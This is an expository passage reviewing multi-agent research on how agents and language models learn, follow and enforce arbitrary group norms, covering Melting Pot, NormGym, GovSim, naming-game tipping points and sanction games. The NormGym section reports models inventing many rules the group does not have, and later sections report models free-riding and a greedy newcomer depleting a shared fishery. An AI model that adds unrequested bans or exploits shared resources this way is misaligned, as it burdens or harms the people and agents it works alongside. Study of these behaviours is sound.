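Another 2021 scenario reverses the roles, with one green planter visiting a group that prefers red. The return of self-interested A3C agents fell from 63.8 in training to 42.6 in the test, and that of OPRE agents fell from 61.4 to 36.4, while that of V-MPO agents rose from 33.1 to 60.7. One green planter among sixteen players is unlikely to explain such large changes in both directions. The random draw of residents may also have given the test group more or fewer planters than the training group.

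In 2022, Agapiou and colleagues added the scenario in which agents visit a group that plants red. They saved copies of the agents at intervals during training, tested each copy in all three scenarios, and plotted the returns next to the agents' return as a group in training. Visitors that prefer red earn more among red planters, however well they adapt. Each curve also averages three runs, which may have settled on different colours.

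Some agents can evidently earn a good return in a group with a different convention, but the results don't show whether any visitor kept its old norm, adopted the local one or enforced it correctly.

### Training with older versions of the group

One way to prepare agents for unfamiliar co-players is to train them with players of many skill levels. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) do this in *RPM* with a method called ranked policy memory. Like Fictitious Co-Play, it reuses partly trained agents. During training, it stores copies of the agents' policies and sorts them into bins by the return they earned at the time. At the start of some episodes, it picks a random bin for each player, then a random policy from that bin. The current agents learn from the resulting games.

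The bins matter because agents play badly for much of training. In a Stag Hunt run, more than 600 stored policies had low returns. Suppose a memory holds 700 policies, and 600 of them are poor and fill five of its 20 bins. Drawing a policy at random from the whole memory would give a poor one 86% of the time, but drawing a bin first and then a policy from it would give a poor one only 25% of the time.

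Qiu and colleagues trained agents on six games for 200 million frames and tested them in one scenario from each game. They report returns up to about 402% higher on average than those of MAPPO, the same learning algorithm without the memory. In the Pure Coordination scenario, their agents earned 0.76, compared with 0.22 when they drew policies without the bins.

The percentage improvement is large partly because the baseline, MAPPO, did poorly in most of these scenarios. For comparison, plain A3C agents averaged between 1.1 and 4.0 in the 2021 Pure Coordination scenarios after about five times as much training. If the two papers measured returns the same way, the memory improved MAPPO's returns, but they were still not good.

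The method's results also depend heavily on bin width. Widening the bins from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the Pure Coordination return from 0.76 to 0.40, and Qiu and colleagues say finding a good width takes several attempts. If a researcher judged those attempts by their scores with unfamiliar co-players, those co-players would no longer be completely held out.

RPM produces a policy that should be robust to many kinds of partner, and the agent doesn't learn further during the test. The agent may also have learned to respond to what its partner does, but the Stag Hunt result doesn't show whether it has. All seven residents in that test hunt stags, so a visitor that always hunts stags does as well as one that watches its partners first. Unlike ConventionPlay, RPM doesn't include training partners that can switch to another convention, so its agents get no deliberate practice at leading others to a better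 one.

### The 2023 contest

The Melting Pot contest at the 2023 NeurIPS conference used four games: Allelopathic Harvest, Clean Up, Territory: Rooms and an eight-player version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Trivedi and colleagues report that 23 teams reached the final evaluation, which consisted of 80 episodes in each of 51 hidden scenarios. Eight teams beat the best of the standard algorithms from 2022.

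Much of the progress came from people writing rules for the agents. The winner used a separate hard-coded policy for each game. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes the six best entries, and in Allelopathic Harvest most of them planted a colour that the designers had chosen beforehand:

- Marlshmallows, a team that used only hand-written rules, had its agents eat the nearest ripe berry or, if there was none, turn nearby berries red. They shot green players that came within range. The team also submitted a version that favoured green.
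- The agents of monkey_king, another team with hand-written rules, planted red even when they preferred green berries, and shot green and blue players.
- Tess-v1 rewarded its agents for planting red and for shooting anyone who planted another colour.
- MeltingTeam rewarded planting red and penalised changing red berries to another colour. It wanted to reward whichever colour was dominant at the time, but ran out of time.

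Agents like these keep their old norm by design. In a group that plants green, the agents of the second and third teams would plant a different colour and shoot residents for planting green. They can still score well if they avoid the residents' beams and find plenty to eat, or if the scenario puts them in the majority.

After Tess-v1's agents had trained together for a while, they all planted only red, so there were no offenders left to shoot, and the agents forgot that doing so was worthwhile. The team solved this by training four of its agents with twelve that acted at random, which kept supplying offenders. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected similar forgetting when their classifiers kept learning in an obedient group.

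Some entries did adapt within an episode, but mainly by identifying their teammates. In Clean Up, agents from monkey_king walked to a meeting place in the first 30 steps and lined up. They counted the teammates who had arrived and divided the cleaning and eating among themselves. In Territory: Rooms, agents from Marlshmallows began with a fixed sequence of moves and assumed that any neighbour that didn't perform it was a stranger. These methods help a team coordinate, but they don't require an agent to learn anything about the strangers' customs.

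The rules monkey_king used for the Prisoner's Dilemma came closer to that. Its agents began by cooperating and switched to defection after others defected repeatedly. They responded to how their co-players treated them, although a person wrote the rule in advance.

The contest's organisers estimated how well eight of the submissions handled each game. All eight had low estimates for Allelopathic Harvest and the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the high overall rankings probably came more from the other two games than from success with the residents' planting conventions.

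### What the winners were good at

When Tešić and colleagues estimated the entries' cooperative abilities, they used seven, including following conventions, reciprocity and forgiveness. Each entry has a probability θⱼ of meeting demand j when a scenario contains it, and a base chance ρ that applies when the demand is absent. The expected score in scenario i is the product

Λᵢ = ∏ⱼ [(1 − δᵢⱼ)ρ + δᵢⱼθⱼ],

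where δᵢⱼ is 1 if scenario i contains demand j and 0 if it doesn't.

An entry can therefore score higher than another even when it is weaker in the ability a scenario demands. Suppose entry A has a base chance of 0.95 and a convention-following ability of 0.5, while entry B has 0.85 and 0.8. In a scenario that demands only convention following, A is expected to score 0.95⁶ × 0.5 ≈ 0.37 and B 0.85⁶ × 0.8 ≈ 0.30. In a scenario with no demands, A's lead grows, with expected scores of 0.70 for A and 0.32 for B.

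The real entries showed a similar pattern, with some lower-ranked entries doing better in abilities including following conventions and reciprocity. Tešić and colleagues suggest that some successful teams specialised in situations where cooperation brought no extra reward. The estimates are rough, because some of the demands appeared in few scenarios and the model predicted several entries' scores poorly.

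This analysis can't separate sanctioning from teaching, because Trivedi and colleagues labelled exactly the same scenarios as demanding both. Tešić and colleagues therefore kept only teaching, and the entries hardly differed on it. An entry that scored well in those scenarios might have been good at either.

### From pixels to language

Some later research uses the Melting Pot games without unfamiliar co-players. *CoDreamer* (2024) trains agents that communicate while learning to predict how their environment will change. Its agents clearly outperformed a standard method in four of the games, but they played only with their training partners and shared a single reward. The results are therefore evidence about learning to cooperate with familiar partners, where a mismatch of conventions can't arise.

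*Hypothetical Minds* (2024) uses a language-model agent in Melting Pot. The agent forms hypotheses in words about what its co-players are trying to do and revises these hypotheses as it watches them play. It therefore adapts within the episode, and more explicitly than an agent that tracks its partners only through the state of a neural network. However, a hypothesis about a co-player's strategy is not necessarily a hypothesis about a norm. For example, a visitor can't infer from "This player always plants green" whether it will be shot for planting red.

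In the Concordia Contest, held at NeurIPS in 2024, entrants designed agents that use a language model to play people in text worlds resembling tabletop role-playing games. The agents had to cooperate in groups that included strangers, in situations the entrants had not seen during development, according to *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), an announcement from CBMM, a research centre at MIT. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Concordia Contest* lists Taehun Cha, a doctoral student at Korea University, as the winner.

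Concordia differs from Melting Pot mainly in that agents face a new situation as well as new partners. A Melting Pot agent can practise the physical game for a billion steps before it meets unfamiliar partners, whereas a Concordia agent has to work out from the text what kind of situation it is in and who its partners are. It can also change its behaviour as the conversation goes on. If it does badly, either the situation or the partners could be the reason.

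*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) presents results from the contest and treats cooperation as the ability to find and use opportunities for mutual gain with many kinds of partner. That definition suits negotiation, where a good agreement benefits both sides, better than it suits arbitrary rules such as dress codes. Nobody gains directly when a newcomer follows a dress code, so a measure of mutual gain would reflect the newcomer's compliance only if the group punished violators or refused to work with them.

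## How newcomers fare in a group with a hidden rule

A test of whether newcomers follow arbitrary rules has to count violations directly, as NormGym does. Li and colleagues place one newcomer in a group that already follows an arbitrary norm, and the environment records every move that breaks it. They want to measure normative competence, which they define as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that drew them, and adjust both one's own behaviour and what one sanctions in others. NormGym tests all of this except whether the newcomer adjusts what it sanctions in others.

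### The café and its rules

Each episode takes place on a grid laid out like one of ten public places, such as a café, a library or a post office. The grid holds six to ten agents, each with two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving. The agents belong to three groups, which wear orange, green and blue shirts. Scripts control every agent except the newcomer and plan a short route to each goal.

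An agent gets 10 points for each goal. It loses 0.1 points per step, 5 for a collision it causes and 20 for each move that breaks the norm. A red cross that everyone can see appears on the offender for one step. The 50 norms fall into four families.

| Family | Norms | What decides whether a move is allowed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where the agent goes | Nobody may leave through the bottom door |
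| Procedure | 11 | When or how the agent moves | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns |
| Coordination | 16 | Where the others are queuing | The queue goes one step left of the counter, then straight back |
| Allocation | 11 | Who is using the shared doors, seats or space | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right |

The newcomer first spends 200 steps in the café. At least one resident doesn't know the norm either, so the newcomer can see some violations besides its own. If the newcomer is a language model, it gets an image of the grid, a list of everyone's positions and a record of its last ten steps. It replies with a move, its best guess at the norm and its confidence in that guess.

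Li and colleagues then freeze the last guess and give it to the newcomer in six test episodes, three in the café and three in a layout it hasn't seen. All the residents now follow the norm. Each episode gets two scores. Task success is half a point for each goal reached, whether or not the newcomer broke the norm. Joint success requires reaching both goals without breaking the norm.

### One rule from the first visit to the test

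One hidden rule forbids leaving through the bottom door. The newcomer's prompt mentions that a social norm may apply but doesn't describe it. The newcomer might take a seat, walk out through the bottom door because it is nearest, and lose 20 points. It then comes back in as a new customer with its memory intact, so it gets several tries within the 200 steps. It can also watch residents leave through the other two doors, and may occasionally see the resident who doesn't know the rule get a red cross for using the bottom one.

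In the test, the newcomer has to sit at the bottom right and then leave by a door of its choice. The comparison below uses invented distances for three ways the newcomer could spend the episode.

| What the newcomer does | Steps | Points | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves by the bottom door | 15 | 20 − 1.5 − 20 = −1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves by the right door | 19 | 20 − 1.9 = 18.1 | 1 | 1 |
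| Stands still | 100 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that obeys the rule takes four more steps and loses 0.4 points for them. One violation cancels the reward for both goals, so an agent that knows the rule never gains by breaking it. A newcomer that breaks the rule during the test can still see that it has been marked, but by then the episode has failed.

### The scores

These are the percentages of test episodes that ended in joint success. The columns for the four families give results in the café.

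| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human on each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

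Four smaller models with public weights scored between 0% and 4%. A script that ignored the norm reached all its goals but never achieved joint success, so a newcomer can't pass these tests by luck.

Opus 5 completed its task in 95.7% of café episodes, but in at least 36% of episodes it broke the norm while reaching both goals. Weaker models also made the residents take longer to reach their own goals and earn less.

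When GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the norm for itself, it fell 56 percentage points short of a perfect score. Telling it the norm in advance raised its score by about 47 points, so most of its difficulty lay in finding out what the norm was. The other nine points came from failing to follow a norm it knew. The gain was largest for queues, where its score rose from 20.8% to 91.7%. Li and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison with Opus 5, whose failures may have a different mix of causes.

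The two best models perform only slightly worse on new layouts, where the doors and furniture are different. This suggests that they learned something about the norm and didn't just memorise routes.

The ranking of the top two models is less certain than the 11-point lead suggests. Each model went through one learning phase per norm, then used the same frozen guess in all three café tests that followed. A wrong guess can spoil all three tests, so the lead rests on 50 guesses per model rather than 150 independent trials. The differences for a single family are even less certain, because each family has only 11 to 16 norms.

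The human score of 88% shows that people can solve the tasks, which is what Li and colleagues wanted to check, but it doesn't show that a typical person would beat Opus 5. Fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, so about four people tried each norm, and the paper reports only the best result for each norm. The 88% corresponds to 22 of the 25 norms. If each person had only a 40% chance of passing on a given norm, at least one of four would still pass 87% of the time.

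### Reinforcement learning agents that mostly wait

Li and colleagues also trained deep Q-networks (DQN), a standard reinforcement learning method in which a neural network estimates the future reward of each possible action. For each norm, they trained a new agent for a million steps in the café. One version (MLP) took the map as input in the form of a list of numbers, and the other (CNN) processed it with filters like those used in image recognition.

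| Agent | Penalties in training | Task success, café | Joint success, café | Joint success, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Yes | 10.7 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| CNN | Yes | 16.0 | 12.7 | 2.0 |
| MLP | No | 100.0 | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| CNN | No | 98.3 | 8.7 | 4.0 |

The agents learned to run their errands almost perfectly when there were no penalties for violations and collisions, but mostly stopped running them when there were. In the café tests, the agents trained with penalties waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they only waited. Towards the end of training, the average return was −25.4 for MLP agents and −20.8 for CNN agents, both below the −20 that an agent would have earned by standing still for a whole 200-step training episode.

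The newcomers tend to hold back, and some of this caution makes sense for agents that haven't worked out the rule. Breaking the door rule once only cancels the reward for the errand, but under the rule that allows movement only on even turns, an agent that walks 15 steps in a row breaks the norm at least seven times and loses 140 points or more. Until the agent discovers the pattern, it loses far fewer points by waiting. This may be why almost all the successes came from access norms and none from procedure or coordination norms.

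Extra rewards for moving closer to the goal got the agents walking again, but the agents didn't learn to comply. Task success for the CNN agents rose from 16.0% to 54.7%, while joint success fell from 12.7% to 7.3%.

The reinforcement learning agents in earlier sections that learned to avoid poisonous berries, and those that settled on a colour to plant, were tested for compliance in the same physical game they had trained in. In NormGym, the little compliance that agents had learned nearly disappeared when the norm stayed the same and only the room layout changed. An agent's compliance in the game it trained in is therefore weak evidence that it has learned a rule it can apply elsewhere.

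The norm alone doesn't explain the fall. Agents trained without penalties also did worse in new rooms, where their task success dropped to 23.7% for MLP and 34.3% for CNN. They had seen only one layout and had trained for about a thousandth as long as Melting Pot's standard agents. Agents trained on many layouts and many norms might do much better. The language models also had the advantage of general knowledge and were prompted to look for a norm.

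### Learning from one's own mistakes

To see how the language models learned, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each model's stated guess at every step from 1 (an unrelated rule) to 7 (the right one). A panel of 30 people mostly agreed with a sample of these ratings. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 steps, then levelled off below full accuracy. The models continued to break the norm after that, so they still received evidence but made little use of it.

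The model's guesses improved most after its own violations, less after it saw someone else commit one, and hardly at all after it saw others comply. Most people who took the test, however, said they had relied on watching others, or on a combination of that and their own mistakes.

Part of this asymmetry is reasonable, because a red cross identifies one forbidden move, while a permitted move is compatible with dozens of possible norms. An ideal learner would also update its beliefs more after a violation than after one ordinary step, but it would add up the evidence from the many ordinary steps.

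In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed from step 40 to step 96 that agents must not move when someone from another group was within six squares. During that period, other agents made 173 such moves without penalty. Every violation in NormGym brings a red cross, so any one of those moves was enough to rule the belief out. The model dropped it only after its own move drew a penalty at step 96.

The test design probably increases the asymmetry. The newcomer's text record notes when the newcomer was sanctioned and keeps up to five older sanctions after they leave the ten-step window, but it doesn't record sanctions against other agents. Those appear only as a red cross in the image for that step, and the model has no record of them at the next step unless it mentioned them in its own reasoning. A model that appears to ignore other agents' punishments may therefore have missed them in the image or lost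 track of them later. Logging everyone's sanctions in the same way would show how much of the asymmetry comes from the models rather than the test design.

If the gap is real, these newcomers benefit little from the kind of public sanctions that helped the CNM agents. A newcomer that learns mainly from its own offences has to keep breaking the rule to learn it, even in a group whose members constantly demonstrate it.

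Language models also have trouble benefiting from their peers in other settings. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, had groups of ten agents repeatedly choose among 25 options with unknown average payoffs. Before choosing, an agent could look at what another agent had just picked and earned. A simple algorithm earned clearly more when it could look, but three small language models showed no clear gain in reward for the same amount of computation.

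These agents had a different problem from those in NormGym. When agents running GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models, copied an option, in 93% of comparable cases it was better than anything they had found alone. But their groups then tried fewer options, so there were fewer discoveries to copy. The agents were learning what earns rewards, which is easier to copy than a rule about what is allowed.

### Extra rules and copied habits

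A newcomer might pass NormGym's tests by copying whatever the residents do, without working out which of their habits the group enforces. To check this, Li and colleagues took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect score and gave all the residents an extra habit unrelated to the norm. The residents all left by the same door in the procedure norms and paused after every step in the access and allocation norms.

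GPT-5.6 Sol still scored 100% on six of the eight norms but did worse on the two that forbid using a particular door. With the bottom-door rule, it inferred rules about queuing and giving way from the residents' pauses and missed the rule about the door. Li and colleagues conclude that imitation doesn't generally explain the model's success, although a consistent but irrelevant habit can interfere with learning.

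The test is fairly lenient. It covers only norms that the model had already mastered, and copying doesn't always lower the score. A newcomer that copied the pauses would take about twice as long but could still reach both goals without a violation. For procedure norms, the instructions name the door the newcomer must leave by, so copying the residents' choice would mean disobeying the instructions. The better evidence is that the model never named the added habit as the norm.

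The models' final guesses contain many rules that the group doesn't have. Li and colleagues split each guess into separate rules and compared them with the true norm. Opus 5 often listed four or more rules. Of all the rules it listed, 43% were invented and another 29% restated its instructions, such as to avoid collisions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends left from the counter, but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. The Bayesian newcomers that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan built also tended to accept false rules alongside true ones.

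Invented bans have little effect on joint success because each usually adds only a few steps, and the newcomer has 100 steps to finish. Opus 5 can therefore have the highest score while believing in many bans that aren't part of the norm. These inventions would matter much more if newcomers could sanction others, since a newcomer that enforced everything on Opus 5's list would punish many residents for harmless behaviour.

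Wynn and colleagues found much more copying in their debates, where the only sanction is a refusal to answer. In one version, they limited the newcomer's replies to 200 words and gave other members long-winded habits that nobody enforced, such as opening with a sonnet. Copying the sonnet would leave a newcomer little room for its answer or for the actual rule. Most newcomers copied such habits anyway. Accuracy and compliance both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the models they used for norm learning. Young children, by comparison, copy pointless actions less when copying has a drawback.

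The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the gap. A red cross marks a single move, while a refusal applies to a whole message with many features that might have caused it. The newcomer in the debates was also a small model, Gemma 3 4B, which is far less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and had a separate component that edited its messages to fit the norm.

In the debates, compliance could also depend heavily on what an arbitrary rule required. Newcomers complied most often, 61% of the time, when they had to add a symbol or fixed phrase, and 32% of the time when they had to keep track of the whole message. With one combination of model and component, the newcomer followed a rule to open its messages with the invented word "gramblix" in 62% of cases, but followed the same rule with the word "zorbax" in only 1.6%. These two rules are equally arbitrary and have the same form, so a score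 on a handful of arbitrary norms may be a poor predictor of compliance with another.

### Training on some norms and testing on others

Li and colleagues tried to teach normative competence to a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They split the 50 norms into 33 for training and 17 for testing, and trained a separate copy of the model for each family of norms. This tests, for example, whether practice with some queuing rules helps a model discover a new one.

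They used four training tasks. In each one, the model sees the history of an episode and answers a question about it, and an automatic check scores the answer. The model gives four answers to each question, and training reinforces an answer by the amount its score exceeds the average of the other three:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/3) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ.

If one answer is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right answer gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1/3. The table gives percentages for accuracy on the practised task before and after training, and then for joint success when the trained model had to discover new norms in the café.

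| Training task | What the model practises | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm Selection | Picking the group's norm from a list | 16.6 | 47.0 | 3.9 |
| Compliant Action | Choosing a permitted move that makes good progress | 26.0 | 55.7 | 2.0 |
| Norm Judgment | Deciding whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4 | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Action + Judgment | Both of the previous two tasks | 39.7 | 70.2 | 13.7 |

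The untrained model had a joint success of 0%. Every kind of training clearly improved the skill it targeted, including on norms that the model hadn't practised, but little of the improvement carried over to full episodes. The practice questions came with a history that somebody else had produced, whereas a newcomer in an episode has to gather its own evidence, keep track of it and act on it for 200 steps.

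Norm Judgment is the part of NormGym closest to enforcement, and it trains much the same skill as the CNM agents' classifier. The trained model judged correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but never completed a test episode. This suggests that an agent can judge others' behaviour fairly well without being able to comply itself.

The rise to 13.7% is encouraging, but it represents only seven successes in 51 test episodes. Each held-out norm had three episodes, so the successes could come from as few as three norms. The fairest comparison is with Compliant Action, which had one success, because both models started from a version trained to imitate successful runs by language models on the training norms. The Norm Judgment model skipped that stage, so its lack of successes may partly reflect a worse starting point.

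After training, the models still barely changed their guesses when they saw other agents comply or be punished. A larger model might have learned more from the same training.

### Newer models, and a test without other agents

NormGym's scores come from models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced. ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players must work out the rules of unfamiliar games by trial and error, gives some idea of how quickly a related skill has improved. In July 2026, Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 38.3% after OpenAI changed two settings, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

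Newer models would therefore probably do better in NormGym too. It is hard to say how much better, because a player in ARC-AGI-3 is alone and gets all its evidence from its own actions, which is the kind of evidence NormGym's newcomers already used best. A model could become very good at learning from its own mistakes and still ignore 173 moves by another player.

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra also show how much memory can matter. The model scored lower when it carried forward notes it had chosen to keep, and higher when it could also reuse its earlier reasoning. NormGym's newcomers see ten recent steps, a few old penalties and their latest guess. Some of what looks like poor social learning may be due to limited memory, and the same models could score higher with a fuller record.

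*NormAct* (2026) tests whether a model that plans actions in a simulated scene will follow an unstated social norm, such as using a crosswalk or asking permission. A model can know such norms from its training data. A newcomer in NormGym has no such source for the rule that orange shirts leave by the left door, so its score depends much more on what it learns from the group.

### An unusually clear and patient group

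In most respects, NormGym's group is easier to learn from than a real one. The norm never changes, every violation draws an immediate and visible mark, and almost everyone else complies. If members punished only one violation in ten, an unpunished move would no longer rule out the belief that the norm forbids it. The newcomer would have to see about 22 such moves go unpunished before the odds of that belief fell by a factor of ten, since 0.9²² ≈ 0.1. Late sanctions would also make it harder to tell which recent move had caused them.

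The newcomer learns each norm from scratch, so the scores measure how well an agent adopts a local norm when it has no old one to give up. A fairer test of moving between groups would let the newcomer learn one norm in the café for 200 steps, then move it without warning to a café with the opposite norm. Researchers could then count how often it followed each norm.

In the café, the environment enforces the rule. It detects the violation, deducts the points and draws the cross, while the residents continue their errands. This makes the rule only partly a norm in the sense used here, because no member gives up anything to uphold it. The residents also follow their scripts regardless of what the newcomer does. In a group of learning agents, residents who repeatedly saw a newcomer use the bottom door might start using it themselves.

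## Whether a group's norm survives newcomers who do not share it

Unlike NormGym's scripted residents, the members of most groups can change in response to a newcomer. Most recent evidence on whether they do comes from groups of language models.

### A greedy newcomer among careful fishers

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a set of games in which five language-model agents share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishery version, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, then learn what everyone caught and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. Starting from a full lake, each agent can therefore take 10 tons every month without depleting it. The pasture and pollution versions use the same arithmetic, with grass or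 clean river water instead of fish. Agents can complain about one that takes too much, but they can't fine or expel it.

Most of the 15 models that Piatti and colleagues tested exhausted the resource in less than two months on average. GPT-4o did best, with 8 of its 15 runs lasting the full year. To test how robust its agreements were, the researchers gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a limit, then added a fifth that had not seen those months. The newcomer's prompt told it to make money and not to care whether any fish were left. With the newcomer, only 5 of 15 runs lasted the year, and the average total harvest per agent fell from 66.0 units to 34.8.

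The groups survived the newcomer in all five runs of the fishing version of the game, but in none of the pasture or pollution runs. The pastures lasted 4.4 months on average, so they collapsed almost as soon as the newcomer arrived. The resource can run out before the residents have talked to the newcomer, for example if four residents take 10 units each and the newcomer takes the other 60. In one fishery run, the newcomer's first catch was large but not large enough to collapse the fishery, and the newcomer took less in later months after the residents had argued with it.

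The pollution groups lasted only 3.4 months on average, so at least one failed before the newcomer had taken anything. The comparison groups also had five members from the start, and their prompts lacked the instruction to care about their village that the residents' prompts included here. The overall drop from eight surviving runs to five is therefore weak evidence about newcomers. The fishery runs are more informative and suggest that talk can be enough if the group survives the first month.

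### Newer models and the power to expel

A newcomer that overfishes by mistake may be easier to persuade. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini in ratios of four to one and two to three. They found that the stronger model could persuade the weaker one to fish sustainably, again by talk alone. But talk only works on offences that members can see, and *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) describes a lake that collapses because one agent overfishes in secret.

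Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, gave groups much stronger tools. He used eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where agents that catch too little eventually starve. Agents could write laws as short computer programs, preview their effects and vote on them. A law could cap catches, fine members or remove them. With plenty of fish, 75% of groups that could make laws lasted all 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 52.5% of groups that could not. Each figure comes from 40 runs, and the difference is not significant after correction for the number of tests. When there were too few fish for everyone, lawmaking barely helped.

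No outsider joined Rehm's groups, but their votes give some idea of how they might treat one. About 17% of the 2,171 proposals in the main experiment would have removed a member whom the preview named, and only 1.6% of those passed. Rehm then put slightly different versions of one removal law to new votes. Voters approved it 8% of the time when it took effect at once and the preview named the victim, but 55% of the time when the removal was deferred to a later round. A group might therefore find it easier to adopt an expulsion rule before a newcomer arrives than to expel a newcomer it already has. However, removal in these games mainly served to leave fewer members to support, and agents might be more willing to expel an offender.

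### How a minority overturns a convention

Even one outsider that never adapts can sometimes convert a whole group. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play a naming game in which two randomly paired agents each pick a letter. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its last few encounters, and its prompt doesn't mention a wider population. Groups of 24 agents choosing among ten letters still settled on a single letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

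The researchers then started with populations in which every agent used the same letter, either Q or M, and added agents that always used the other. The table shows the smallest number of these added agents that converted the rest.

| Model | Population | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
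| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

A population of Llama 3.1 agents that had agreed on the letter Q drifted to M on its own. These letters are conventions rather than norms, because a mismatch penalizes both agents equally and neither can single out the other for punishment.

An invented example shows why there is a tipping point at all. A population of 100 agents uses Q, except for a few committed agents that always use M. In each round, every uncommitted agent meets three partners, and it uses M in the next round if at least two of them did. If q is the share of the population using M, the chance of meeting at least two such partners is 3q² − 2q³. With a committed share c, the share using M in the next round is

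q′ = c + (1 − c)(3q² − 2q³).

| Committed agents | M-users at the start | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 16 | 17 |
| 15 | 15 | 34 | 63 | 100 |

The tipping point is one ninth of the population, or about 11 committed agents. Ten win a few converts and then stall, because the converts are too rare to produce many more, while fifteen win enough that each round's converts bring in a larger number in the next.

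The tipping point depends heavily on how easily agents switch. If agents switched after meeting a single M-user, any committed minority would eventually win, but if they switched only when all three partners used M, the committed group would have to be two thirds of the population. Ashery and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 agents switch more easily in one direction than the other. After two failed matches in which the agent had tried both letters, it followed its latest partner 85% of the time when that partner had used M, but only 45% when the partner had used Q. Agents with no history showed no clear preference between the letters, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed this asymmetry.

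Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, found the same lopsidedness with four other open models. In one case, 3% of the population could replace one convention with another, while the reverse change took more than 63%. The thresholds varied between runs in small populations but were stable in large ones. For comparison, they cite thresholds of 25% from experiments with people and 10 to 40% from theoretical models. They also found that a convention can be easier to replace than a direct challenge suggests, because a population may reach a rival convention through intermediate ones. The share of newcomers that a group can safely admit therefore varies.

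### Models that can pay to punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose between an institution with costly sanctions and one without. Seven copies of one model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens, joins one of the two institutions, and decides how many tokens to put into that institution's common pot, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among the members. In the sanctioning institution, each member gets 20 more tokens and can spend one to take 3 from another member or to give it 1.

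If all seven agents share a pot, a token returns only about 0.23 to the agent that contributed it, so an agent that keeps all 20 of its tokens is about 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed them. If the other six each spend one token to punish that agent, it loses 18, which is enough to deter free-riding. One agent acting alone would have to spend six tokens to deter it.

The table shows some of the results, along with those of an earlier experiment with people. A free rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer. The figure for people's choice of institution comes from the final rounds.

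| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% | – | 1.66 |

The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before they answer, contributed less than the others. To find out why, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons agents gave for their decisions. Compared with agents whose cooperation grew, agents whose contributions collapsed appealed 32 percentage points more often to the game's equilibrium, in which nobody contributes, and 28 points more often to the benefits of free-riding. They also tended to avoid the sanctioning institution as needlessly complicated. In the other institution, o1-mini reasoned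 that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff, which is correct for any single round.

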